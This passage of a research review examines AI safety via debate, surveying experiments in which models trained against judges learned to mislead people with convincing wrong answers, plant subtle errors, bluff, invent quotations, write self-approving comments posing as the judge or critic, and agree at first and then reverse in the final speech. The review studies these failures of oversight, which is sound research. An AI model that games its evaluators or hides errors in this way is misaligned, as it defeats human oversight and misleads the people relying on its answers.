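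Several limits the team reports would also make obfuscation hard to see. The team switched off the debaters' reasoning to save money, so a critic often named several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust the critic. The prompts limited critiques and rebuttals to three paragraphs. The number of calls grows exponentially with the number of rounds, which rules out deep recursion. The team also didn't test how much the results depend on the prompts, though 30 randomly chosen questions showed the same general trends.

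The sample was also limited to 1,400 solutions, 50 for each of 28 questions. A strategy that the proposer uses once in 1,000 tries would have a 75 percent chance of appearing at least once, but one used once in a million tries would have a 0.14 percent chance. Moreover, the proposer's task was to solve each problem, not to defend an answer known to be wrong.

### Does best-of-N apply enough pressure?

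Arcadia Alignment expects training to push debaters further in much the same direction as best-of-N selection does. It argues that selection changed the proposer's win rate far more than a single reinforcement learning update would, and that best-of-10 was already enough to produce some judge hacking. It also cites *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used both best-of-N and reinforcement learning to optimize against an imperfect reward model. The two methods followed different curves as the model diverged from its starting point, but the relationship between the imperfect score and the true one was similar for both.

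The paper calls best-of-N a weaker optimiser than reinforcement learning and treats success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. It also acknowledges that the comparison is less straightforward with two players, since the earlier work had no opponent who could adapt.

A similar disagreement arose in 2024 under the post announcing Khan and colleagues' results on persuasive debaters. One commenter was surprised that the team had made its debaters more persuasive by selecting outputs (best-of-N) instead of training against the judge, and thought this made the findings generalise much less. A reply called best-of-N a really good approximation of reinforcement learning. Dan Valentine, a co-author of the paper, thought it reasonably approximated "moderate amounts of RL training", but said that actual training would apply much more pressure and produce a wider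 range of debating skill.

There is a good case for using best-of-N to study behaviour that the model already shows in a few percent of its outputs, because selection will find it and the judge's scores will show whether training is likely to reinforce it. Bold type and false confidence are probably examples. The similarity between the two methods' curves is much weaker evidence about a strategy that is missing from the samples, because selection never gets to score it. Reinforcement learning can make such a strategy more likely through a series of small changes, each of which increases the reward, until the model begins to sample it. Arcadia Alignment's two signs of sufficient pressure, a higher win rate and some judge hacking, would both appear even if selection had no chance of finding an obfuscated argument.

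### What access each method needs

| Method | Access to the debater | Access to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics at the starting point | Sampling | Sampling |
| Best-of-N | Sampling | Token probabilities, or many samples per debate |
| Simulated optimisation | Sampling | Sampling |
| Standard reinforcement learning | A fine-tuning service | Sampling |
| Custom training, or study of the model's internal workings | Full weights | Sampling |

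Anyone can sample a commercial model by sending it text and reading its reply. Best-of-N usually needs more from the judge than a yes or no, because many solutions would tie. Sampling the judge five times doesn't help much when many solutions win all five votes. Arcadia Alignment instead used the probability that the judge gave to "yes", and chose open models as judges to do this cheaply.

Token probabilities can also reveal behaviour too rare to show up in samples. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used them to measure choices that their models made about once in 100,000 decisions. Obfuscated arguments are harder to measure this way, because the same strategy can produce an enormous number of texts, and the probability of any one text is a poor guide to the strategy's total probability. Token probabilities might work for a single decision within the argument, such as choosing between a subclaim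 that the opponent can check and one that it can't.

Researchers can train a debater without running their own hardware by using a fine-tuning service such as Tinker. A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' post suggested it as a way to make self-play experiments easier. Elasky and colleagues replied that they wanted to test debate under optimisation pressure but that it might be expensive. Small runs need not be expensive, since a hundred training steps with a 30-billion-parameter model cost roughly $250 in 2026, half of what Arcadia Alignment spent on sampling for one question. Larger models, longer debates and repeated runs quickly raise the price.

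Fine-tuning would also let researchers test whether the reward favours obfuscation separately from whether a debater would discover it. Clay and colleagues first trained some of their models on the target behaviour, so that it was already common when reinforcement learning began. Researchers could do the same with obfuscated arguments and then train the model to win debates. If the arguments became more common, the reward would favour them, though a debater without this fine-tuning might still never discover them. If they disappeared, the model would have found a strategy that wins more easily.

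Researchers with a model's full weights can change the training algorithm, compare versions of the model saved at different stages of training, and examine its internal workings, perhaps to check whether an opponent really doesn't know where an argument's flaw is. Outside researchers have full weights only for open models. The most capable closed models may be better at building obfuscated arguments, but in most cases only their developers can train them to debate.

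## Does training against a judge make wrong answers harder to check when nobody argues back?

In 2024, two research groups trained models without an opponent and then measured how well people could catch the models' mistakes. Their experiments resemble consultancy, except that the models were trained for the task and mostly chose their own answers. Both groups used models that are now several generations old, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

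### Training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could make a model better at persuading people of wrong answers without anyone telling it to. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 read a passage, answered a two-choice question about it, and argued for its answer. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Both tasks have known answers, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for its problem, 34 on average.

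Asking a person to rate every attempt during training would have cost too much, so the team used substitutes. For the passages, it tried two reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings. One was trained on human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected for their debate experiments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from different models. People in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests to check a program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests.

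Afterwards, 35 freelancers judged the answers about passages and ten students judged the programs. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training. The freelancers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their outputs more often and made more mistakes in judging them:

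| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from Khan and colleagues' judges | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

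The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On these questions, evaluators in the first condition ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes per passage both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they had not become careless. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the condition, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't explain the result either.

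The passage model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the model defended one answer throughout, made subtler errors about cause and effect, and invented evidence that people found convincing. It also got better at picking real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer.

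The trained coding model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators could not follow them and had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. The programs also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One wrong program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, yet its error was easier to find because it was in one short, clearly separated function.

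To test whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy went up, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose much less. On the passages, these models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

### A model that could not have known the answer

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the setup may explain much of this. They found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), although the passages averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input did not include the passage, so they could only reward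 arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

They then reran the Chatbot Arena condition with the full passages, a newer Llama model and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

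Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two conditions. The programming result looks more reliable, because the model could read most of the problems in full, although the code truncated about a third of the descriptions. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. The critics reply that the paper never mentions this. They think the reported effects are probably inflated, but they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

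This is a serious objection to the passage results as evidence about ordinary RLHF, because developers try not to train models on questions that the models have no way of answering. It is less serious for debate, because a dishonest debater with an assigned answer can't win by being right, however much of the passage it has read. Wen's model was accidentally in a similar position, because in most cases it could only guess an answer and then try to earn the reward by arguing well. In the corrected setup, the model could find the right answer, and training made it more accurate. One rerun of one condition is weak evidence, but it fits Irving and colleagues' hope that a debater free to choose its answer will find it easier to win honestly.

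### Training for correctness, and training for checkability

In the other 2024 experiment, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family at OpenAI to solve grade-school mathematics problems. They wanted legible solutions rather than persuasive ones, so that people could follow them well enough to spot any mistake.

The baseline model was rewarded only for correct final answers. It became highly accurate, but its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Before this training, contractors with 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones. Afterwards, they were slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve.

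This model's reward didn't depend on anyone's opinion, so it had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Its solutions became hard to check because the reward didn't depend on clarity either. This might not happen in a debate, where a judge could penalize an argument that it can't follow. But if the judge accepts any argument that the opponent fails to refute, a debater could let its arguments become confusing without losing.

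To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover had to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The sneaky prover was prompted to introduce a subtle flaw without pointing it out, and training rewarded it for doing so.

Each round of training had two stages:

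1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and, after the first round, from the provers of earlier rounds as well.
2. The prover then learned to do well against that verifier. A solution with a below-average score earned a penalty. A solution with an above-average score earned a reward if its correctness matched the prover's role, and a penalty if it did not.

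Both models then went back to their starting weights, and only the verifier's collection of examples carried over to the next round.

The researchers were aiming for completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always produces a correct solution that the verifier accepts. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect one. They prove that, in an idealized version of the game where the verifier moves first, both properties hold if and only if neither player can gain by changing strategy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a verifier of limited ability can achieve them, and a verifier that can't tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones can't achieve both.

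On grade-school mathematics, the training worked fairly well. Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training. The prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

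The verifier also became harder to fool. When the team trained new sneaky provers against verifiers from different rounds, the provers generally needed more training steps to find a weakness in later verifiers. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. Training a verifier on earlier tricks can therefore make new ones harder to find, at least when someone can label the examples as right or wrong.

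Meanwhile, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates are splitting the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon covers 400. The solution miscalculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons, and concludes that each flatmate should pay $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay $75. The rest of the solution follows correctly from the wrong quotient. The contractors became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions over the rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

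Because the sneaky prover was instructed to deceive, its behaviour is little evidence of whether training would lead a model to deceive without such instructions. In a version of the experiment closer to debate, the team gave the prover no role and rewarded it only for a high score from the verifier, much as a debater's reward depends only on the judge's verdict. They kept training until fewer than 20 percent of its solutions were correct. A model that had been good at these problems had learned, without being asked to, to write wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the pilot study, however, people's accuracy in judging this prover's solutions did not change significantly from round to round, so learning to fool a small verifier may not produce errors that people find hard to spot.

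### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the legibility tax by making one text serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way, then training another to rewrite the solution for a reader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tests this idea by keeping the solver fixed and training a "translator" to turn its solution into a form that a weaker model can check. The translator has to be faithful, so it can't replace the solver's answer with a different one.

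The paper reports that training was stable and that solutions looked more legible, with no loss of accuracy, but it leaves human evaluation to future work. It also proposes another cause for the tax: the provers in the ordinary game could not reason before writing their proofs.

A translator could help an honest debater whose argument is correct but unreadable, though it might not help her refute her opponent's argument. A faithful translation of a false argument might expose the error, but a dishonest debater has no reason to provide one, and the honest debater can translate only the steps he has written down.

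### From a hurried reader to an equal opponent

Training can make errors harder to find even if nobody tells the model to hide them. Wen's coding model began to write programs that people struggled to read, and Kirchner's model, trained only for correctness, produced solutions that took people longer to judge. So we can't assume that a debater will keep its arguments easy to check just because nobody prompted it to obfuscate.

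But the people in these experiments were much less able than a debate opponent, or had much less time. Errors that were hard for a hurried person to find would not be hard for a capable model with time to look. At a normal reading speed, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes, five times as long as Wen's evaluators had. An opponent that had read the passage could expose an invented quotation at once. The wrong program that passed 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests would have failed at least one of three randomly chosen tests about 98 percent of the time. Anyone with a calculator can find the error in the paint problem.

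Training produced sneaky solutions that, like obfuscated arguments, were mostly sound, with the error confined to a small part. When GPT-4 rated short portions of them, the average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. But the low ratings also mean that GPT-4, which is from the same family as the prover, could still detect the bad part. An argument would be obfuscated only if such a reader couldn't find the error either.

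In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and the helpful prover's solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they say poorly chosen training settings could also be the cause. Their verifier only scored each solution, whereas a debate opponent can work through an argument and name the faulty step. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that equal ability is enough for an opponent to catch every error.

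Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong answers with a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A similar method had scored 99.3 percent, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On Wen's model it did little better than guessing, possibly because nothing in the model's internal activity marked its answers as wrong. A debater who makes an obfuscated argument is partly in the same position, since he can't locate its error.

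Researchers could test whether training hides errors from an equally capable checker by giving a second copy of the trained model plenty of time to find the errors in wrong answers from before and after training. If the copy found far fewer errors in the later answers, training would have hidden errors from more than just people short on time. Neither Wen's team nor Kirchner's made that comparison.

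## What have debaters learned when trained to win?

In Wen's experiments, a model gained whenever a reader missed its error, but debate adds an opponent who gains by pointing the error out. Four training experiments published between 2023 and 2026 give some idea of what models learn when they train against an opponent.

### Two early attempts with short stories

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes the first of these, which Anthropic ran on a reading task where the debaters can see a story and the judge can't. Two copies of Claude 2 argued for opposite answers, each writing one argument without seeing the other's. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the argument for whichever answer the judge preferred and penalized the other.

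The judge was also trained, using the correct answers, and in 50 steps its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A "blind" judge that trained on the same questions without any arguments stayed at about 67 percent, so the gain seems to have come from reading the arguments better. Radhakrishnan found no strong tendency for a given judge to be more accurate when the debaters were more skilful.

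In initial runs, before the judge started training, the debaters learned to open their case for a wrong answer by saying that the right one might appear correct at first glance. The judge favored this opening, but the problem went away once the judge was trained too.

Anthropic's wider plan allowed a debate to end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case, partly to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments. The reported runs didn't test this, because the judge chose between two answers after one speech from each side.

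The second attempt, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the same kind of question and a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B. Arnesen and his co-authors first fine-tuned the model on debates by people and by GPT-4. They then used a modified form of direct preference optimization. In the standard form, a model writes two speeches for the same side and training makes the better one more likely. Their version also accounted for how much better the judge thought that speech was. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model they had fine-tuned on human verdicts, because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72 percent of the time.

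The judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher after debaters were trained to win. Training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement. This was the first clear sign that training debaters, not only the judge, could improve verdicts.

In one published transcript of the trained model, the debaters argue about why a family in a story is travelling. One says they are missionaries and quotes a woman's remark that they can have all the babies they want. The quotation is real, but it doesn't mention a mission, as the opponent points out in its next speech. Anyone who has read the story can easily find this kind of error, as in the earlier debates about short texts.

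### A critic that learned to reject everything

In 2026, two teams moved on to competition mathematics. The judge could now see everything the debaters could, and the proposer chose its own answer.

One team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, as both proposer and critic, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition math questions. In the short debate, the critic responded once to the proposer's solution and the judge decided. In the long debate, the proposer then replied and the critic had the last word. For comparison, the team also trained one proposer against the judge with no critic, and another on the true answers.

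The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every case. With the Llama judge, debate did better than consultancy but worse than training on the true answers, as the team had expected. With a second copy of Qwen as the judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart. That judge could already separate right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

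Meanwhile, in the long debates with the Llama judge, the verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly and by a smaller amount.

Transcripts showed why. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, repeating that it was incomplete and fell short of a proper proof. In the long debates, the critic also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, which gave the proposer nothing to rebut, and then to call it incorrect in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

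The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected so much of its correct work, probably because the algorithm assigns credit by comparing eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge rejects 90 percent of wrong solutions and 70 percent of correct ones. Correct solutions then win three times as often as wrong ones, so training still favours them. The proposer would stop learning mathematics only if the judge's verdict no longer depended on whether the solution was right.

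According to the team, the critic behaved this way because it gains only when the judge rejects the solution and because it speaks last in both versions of the game. The results come from a single random seed, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts, so debate's advantage over consultancy is tentative. The critic's behaviour is better established, since it appeared with both judges.

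### A critic with a word limit

Kenton and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in their 2026 experiment. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

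They limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalized the critic for going over. The critic could still think privately at any length before writing.

| Reward during training | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge's verdict after a debate | 74.7% | Stays roughly level |
| True answers | 77.3% | Stays roughly level |

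Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between an unopposed proposer and one trained on the true answers. The two-point difference is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The last column matters more. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. A developer without an answer key would see only the rising reward and not know when to stop training. With a critic, training for too long reduced accuracy only slightly.

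To track judge hacking, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones is right 90 percent of the time and has a coefficient of 0.73. If a persuasive proposer gets the judge to accept all the correct solutions and 20 of the 25 wrong ones, the judge is right 80 percent of the time, but the coefficient drops to 0.40. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily without a critic and took much longer to fall with one.

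### What the unopposed proposer did

The proposer that trained alone learned to win by writing comments inside its solution that approved of its own work, as if it were the judge or a critic. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30 percent complete, and almost all did by 60 percent. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial.

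One of these solutions is to a problem about a secretary who types letters from a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, each is put on top of the pile, and the secretary types the top one whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague knows only that the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many different orders could the secretary type the remaining letters?

The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch. It then counted the subsets of letters 1 to 7 that might still be in the pile and answered 2^7, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or letter 9 may arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. The proposer also wrote that a critic "can't find flaws", although this run had no critic. The judge went through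 the reasoning, repeated the assumption about letter 9, and accepted the answer.

With a real critic, the proposer did not develop this habit. It still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

### What the critic did

The critic developed two main approaches. One was to point out steps the proposer had skipped or claims the proposer had not justified, which the judge found convincing. The other was to complain about the wording of the problem, for instance that it did not say whether the numbers were real or complex. Complaints about wording sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

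Some of the critic's work was good. In one problem, two sums built from the ratios of three positive numbers add up to 8, and the task is to find the smallest possible product of the two sums. The proposer found a lower limit for one of the sums, assumed that the sum could reach it, and got about 15.86, less than 1 percent below the correct minimum of about 15.97. The critic answered in fewer than 100 words that no three positive numbers bring the sum down to that lower limit. The judge checked this and rejected the solution.

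The critic also bluffed about another solution, which correctly found the two values of x that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The critic said the solution had failed to prove that these were the only values. The judge noted that the values came from a quadratic equation, which has at most two roots, and accepted the solution.

The team matched proposers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier or later stages to find out how long the two sides kept learning. The critic improved during roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer during the first 40 percent. After that, neither improved consistently.

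Debate helped only when the critic was trained too. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than training without a critic. This differs from Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as one selected from ten. Both findings could be true, because the proposer can't adapt to the critic under best-of-N selection. During training, a proposer can learn the blind spots of a fixed critic, just as it learns those of a fixed judge.

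### A weaker judge

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The judge was then unlikely to solve a problem by itself and had to depend on the debaters.

The critic took advantage of this. It mostly stopped discussing the mathematics and relied on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. The judge was easily swayed. The critic's valid criticisms were almost all about copying errors.

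Letting the proposer write a rebuttal made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge without a rebuttal. The weakened judge paid more attention to the mathematics, even though the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. Preliminary runs with the normal judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal.

### Why the two verdicts differ

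The results of the two 2026 experiments seem to conflict on whether debate training causes or reduces judge hacking. Much of the difference comes from the word limit. Before the Gemini team introduced it, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy collapsed in those runs. They now think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. The Qwen critic's only such restriction was a cap of 768 tokens per speech (very roughly 550 words), and it behaved like the unrestricted Gemini critic.

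The judges also differed in ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could reason through a solution and solve most of the problems itself. Llama 3.1 8B was more like the weakened judge, which was fooled by bluffs even under a word limit. The Qwen judge resisted longer than Llama did, which fits the explanation that more capable judges are harder to fool.

Kenton and colleagues give a third reason, the difficulty of the problems. Qwen could already solve most of its problems, and they think this led the other team to handicap it by cutting short its private reasoning. Easy problems also leave a critic with few real errors to find. A critic that objects only to wrong solutions can win at most five of 100 debates if 95 of the solutions are correct, but up to 25 if 75 are correct. In both cases the critic can win more by also attacking correct solutions, but on harder problems training can reinforce finding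 real errors much more often.

Having the last word is a less likely explanation for the difference, because the critic also spoke last in the main Gemini experiment and the judge's performance remained stable.

Finally, the two teams asked different questions. The Gemini team compared judge hacking with and without a critic and found less of it with one. The Qwen team looked at how the judge changed during debate training and found that it got worse. A judge can get worse during a debate run and still do better than it would have without a critic. So I would not treat the experiments as contradictory, since both found that a critic trained to win will exploit the judge when it can.

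### Could an equal opponent find the error?

The table tests the tactics from the four experiments against the strict definition of an obfuscated argument.

| Tactic | Could an equal opponent locate the error? | Would it mislead a careful judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening with a stock phrase the judge likes | The phrase contains no error to locate | No |
| Writing approval in the name of the judge or critic | Yes, it is in plain view | No |
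| Stretching a genuine quotation from a story | Yes, by rereading the story | Not once the opponent objects |
| Taking a shortcut that rests on a false assumption | Usually, by finding a counterexample | Possibly, if nobody objects |
| Declaring the problem flawed | Yes, by rereading the problem | Unlikely |
| Inventing a quotation from the solution | Yes, by comparing it with the solution | No |
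| Agreeing at first and reversing in the last speech | Yes, but the rules leave no turn for a reply | No |
| Calling a correct solution incomplete | There may be no specific claim to refute | Only if the solution is too long to check |

Most of these fail the test immediately, because they exploit a careless judge and a better judge would stop them. The false shortcut comes closest to passing, because it puts one bad step inside an otherwise sensible argument. The judge in the secretary problem tried to follow the reasoning and still missed the bad step. But the solution won because no opponent was there to refute it, which would have taken one sentence asking what happens if the secretary has already typed letter 9.

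We know less about the wrong solutions that survived a debate. Even at peak accuracy, about a quarter of the Gemini proposer's answers to new problems were wrong, and the judge accepted some of them. Kenton and colleagues did a partly automated analysis of the transcripts but say they don't fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents. They did not measure how often the critic could have found the error in a wrong solution that won. Some of those solutions might have contained errors that neither side could find and that the proposer had not hidden on purpose.

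In a side experiment, the team kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The team suspects that the judge was too hard to persuade, or that its votes were too noisy to learn from.

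The judge is a more likely cause of this pattern than obfuscated arguments, although an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument would show the same pattern. The proposer had not trained to win these debates, and half of the critic's task was to defend correct solutions. The result still confirms that a critic can be much better at recognising a wrong answer than at proving to a judge that it is wrong.

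### The claim that a solution is incomplete

In the last row of the table, the Qwen critic complains that a correct solution is not a complete proof. This sounds very much like the second half of Barnes and Christiano's problem, in which a dishonest debater insists that a sound argument contains an error somewhere.

The resemblance is real but limited in these experiments, because the solutions are only one or two pages long. The proposer can defend each step, and a capable judge can read the whole solution. The judge settled the complaint about the logarithms by counting the roots of an equation. A sound argument of a thousand steps would be harder to defend and check this way.

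The judge's mistake was also different. When a critic calls every solution incomplete, the complaint is no evidence that any particular one is wrong. If three-quarters of the solutions are correct, a careful judge who hears the complaint should still give each one a 75 percent chance of being correct. The Llama judge instead changed its verdict because the language was forceful. In a true case of obfuscation, a judge may ignore the rhetoric completely and still be unable to decide.

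Even so, this tactic should concern anyone who plans to use debate on harder questions. Claiming that there must be a gap somewhere takes no skill, unlike building an obfuscated argument, and the Qwen critic learned to do it within about 50 steps. If trained debaters move towards either tactic, we should expect them to start by claiming unspecified gaps. Those claims would begin to mislead careful judges as soon as the solutions became too long to check.

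The instructions for one of the Gemini critics show how hard it is to rule the tactic out. If the critic found no error, it was supposed to tell the judge which part to examine most carefully, rather than say the solution was correct, because "isolating the mistake is difficult, and you may have missed it". This is sensible advice for an honest critic who suspects an obfuscated argument, but a critic that follows it will also cast doubt on sound solutions. In one transcript, the critic asked the judge to look closely at a derivative that the proposer had calculated correctly. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard, and the judge accepted the solution. If the step had been harder to verify, the proposer could have lost the debate because of the same request.

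### Why no debater learned the full strategy

The two 2026 teams describe no debater making a long false argument with an error that neither side could find. Several features of the experiments could explain this, so it doesn't show that training leads debaters away from obfuscation.

The proposer could win by being right. To test whether it would, Kenton and colleagues told it to give a wrong answer and hide one subtle mistake in an otherwise rigorous solution. At first it tried to comply, often clumsily. In one problem it jumped to an answer that its calculations did not support, and sometimes it gave itself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a normally prompted proposer. This supports Irving and colleagues' hope that honesty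 is the easier way to win, but only for problems that the model could mostly learn to solve. On a problem beyond its ability, a proposer can't choose the right answer, so a persuasive wrong one may be the best it can do.

The critic had the opposite incentive, since attacking a correct solution was often the only way to win. This put it in a similar position to a dishonest debater with an assigned side. When the team told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this. But the word limit was too short for an elaborate false case. A 100-word critique contains about ten claims, and the proposer can check them all.

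The limit did not apply to the proposer's solution, so it could also have worked in the proposer's favour. Kenton and colleagues accept that the limit could prevent the critic from explaining subtle errors, which may take more than 100 words to describe. A proposer could then benefit even from errors that the critic had found. Arguments containing such errors would not be obfuscated in the strict sense, but they would win for a similar reason.

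Debaters could also use simpler tricks, which transferred easily from one problem to another. When the Gemini team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the gap in performance between training problems and new ones grew a lot for a model learning from true answers, but only a little for one learning to please the judge. The team suggests that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skill varies from one kind of problem to the next. Obfuscation is more like mathematical skill, because the general method may carry over but each argument needs its own set of uncertain subclaims.

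Some of the final answers were also easy to check. The judge had to decide whether the proposer's answer was correct, and the normal judge could work out about two-thirds of the answers alone. If it gets 704 for the secretary problem, it should reject an argument for 128, however intricate. On the remaining third, the judge depends more on the debate. Exposing a bad step may not be enough for the critic to win there, because flawed reasoning can still produce the right number, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. Obfuscation would be most useful on questions where nobody can calculate the answer independently, but researchers would also find it hardest to measure on those questions.

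Lastly, these debates lacked the recursion that lets a dishonest debater gain from each extra layer of subclaims. The longest had four speeches, and the judge read the whole exchange, so a proposer who added another layer would only have given the critic more text to find mistakes in.

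## Can the rules of debate make obfuscation lose?

A debater's reward for obfuscating depends on how the judge treats an argument that nobody has refuted. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a debater has to defend a wrong answer. If a plain lie wins one debate in ten and loses the rest, it scores −0.8 on average. An obfuscated argument that always ends in a draw scores 0, so once the debater happens to produce one, reinforcement learning will favour it over the lie. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes obfuscation under the older rules as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

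Better rules would need to be both complete and sound. Rules are complete if an honest debater with the right answer can win against any opponent, and sound if an honest opponent can defeat any defence of a wrong answer. Rejecting every long argument would give soundness without completeness.

### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, obtained both properties by giving up recursion. They model human judgement as an oracle, a theoretical device that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. The debaters follow a set of instructions, and some steps need the oracle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, gives the example of reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws,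 keep the randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results. Judging whether a flaw is "clear" takes a person, so that step needs the oracle.

The debate then has three steps:

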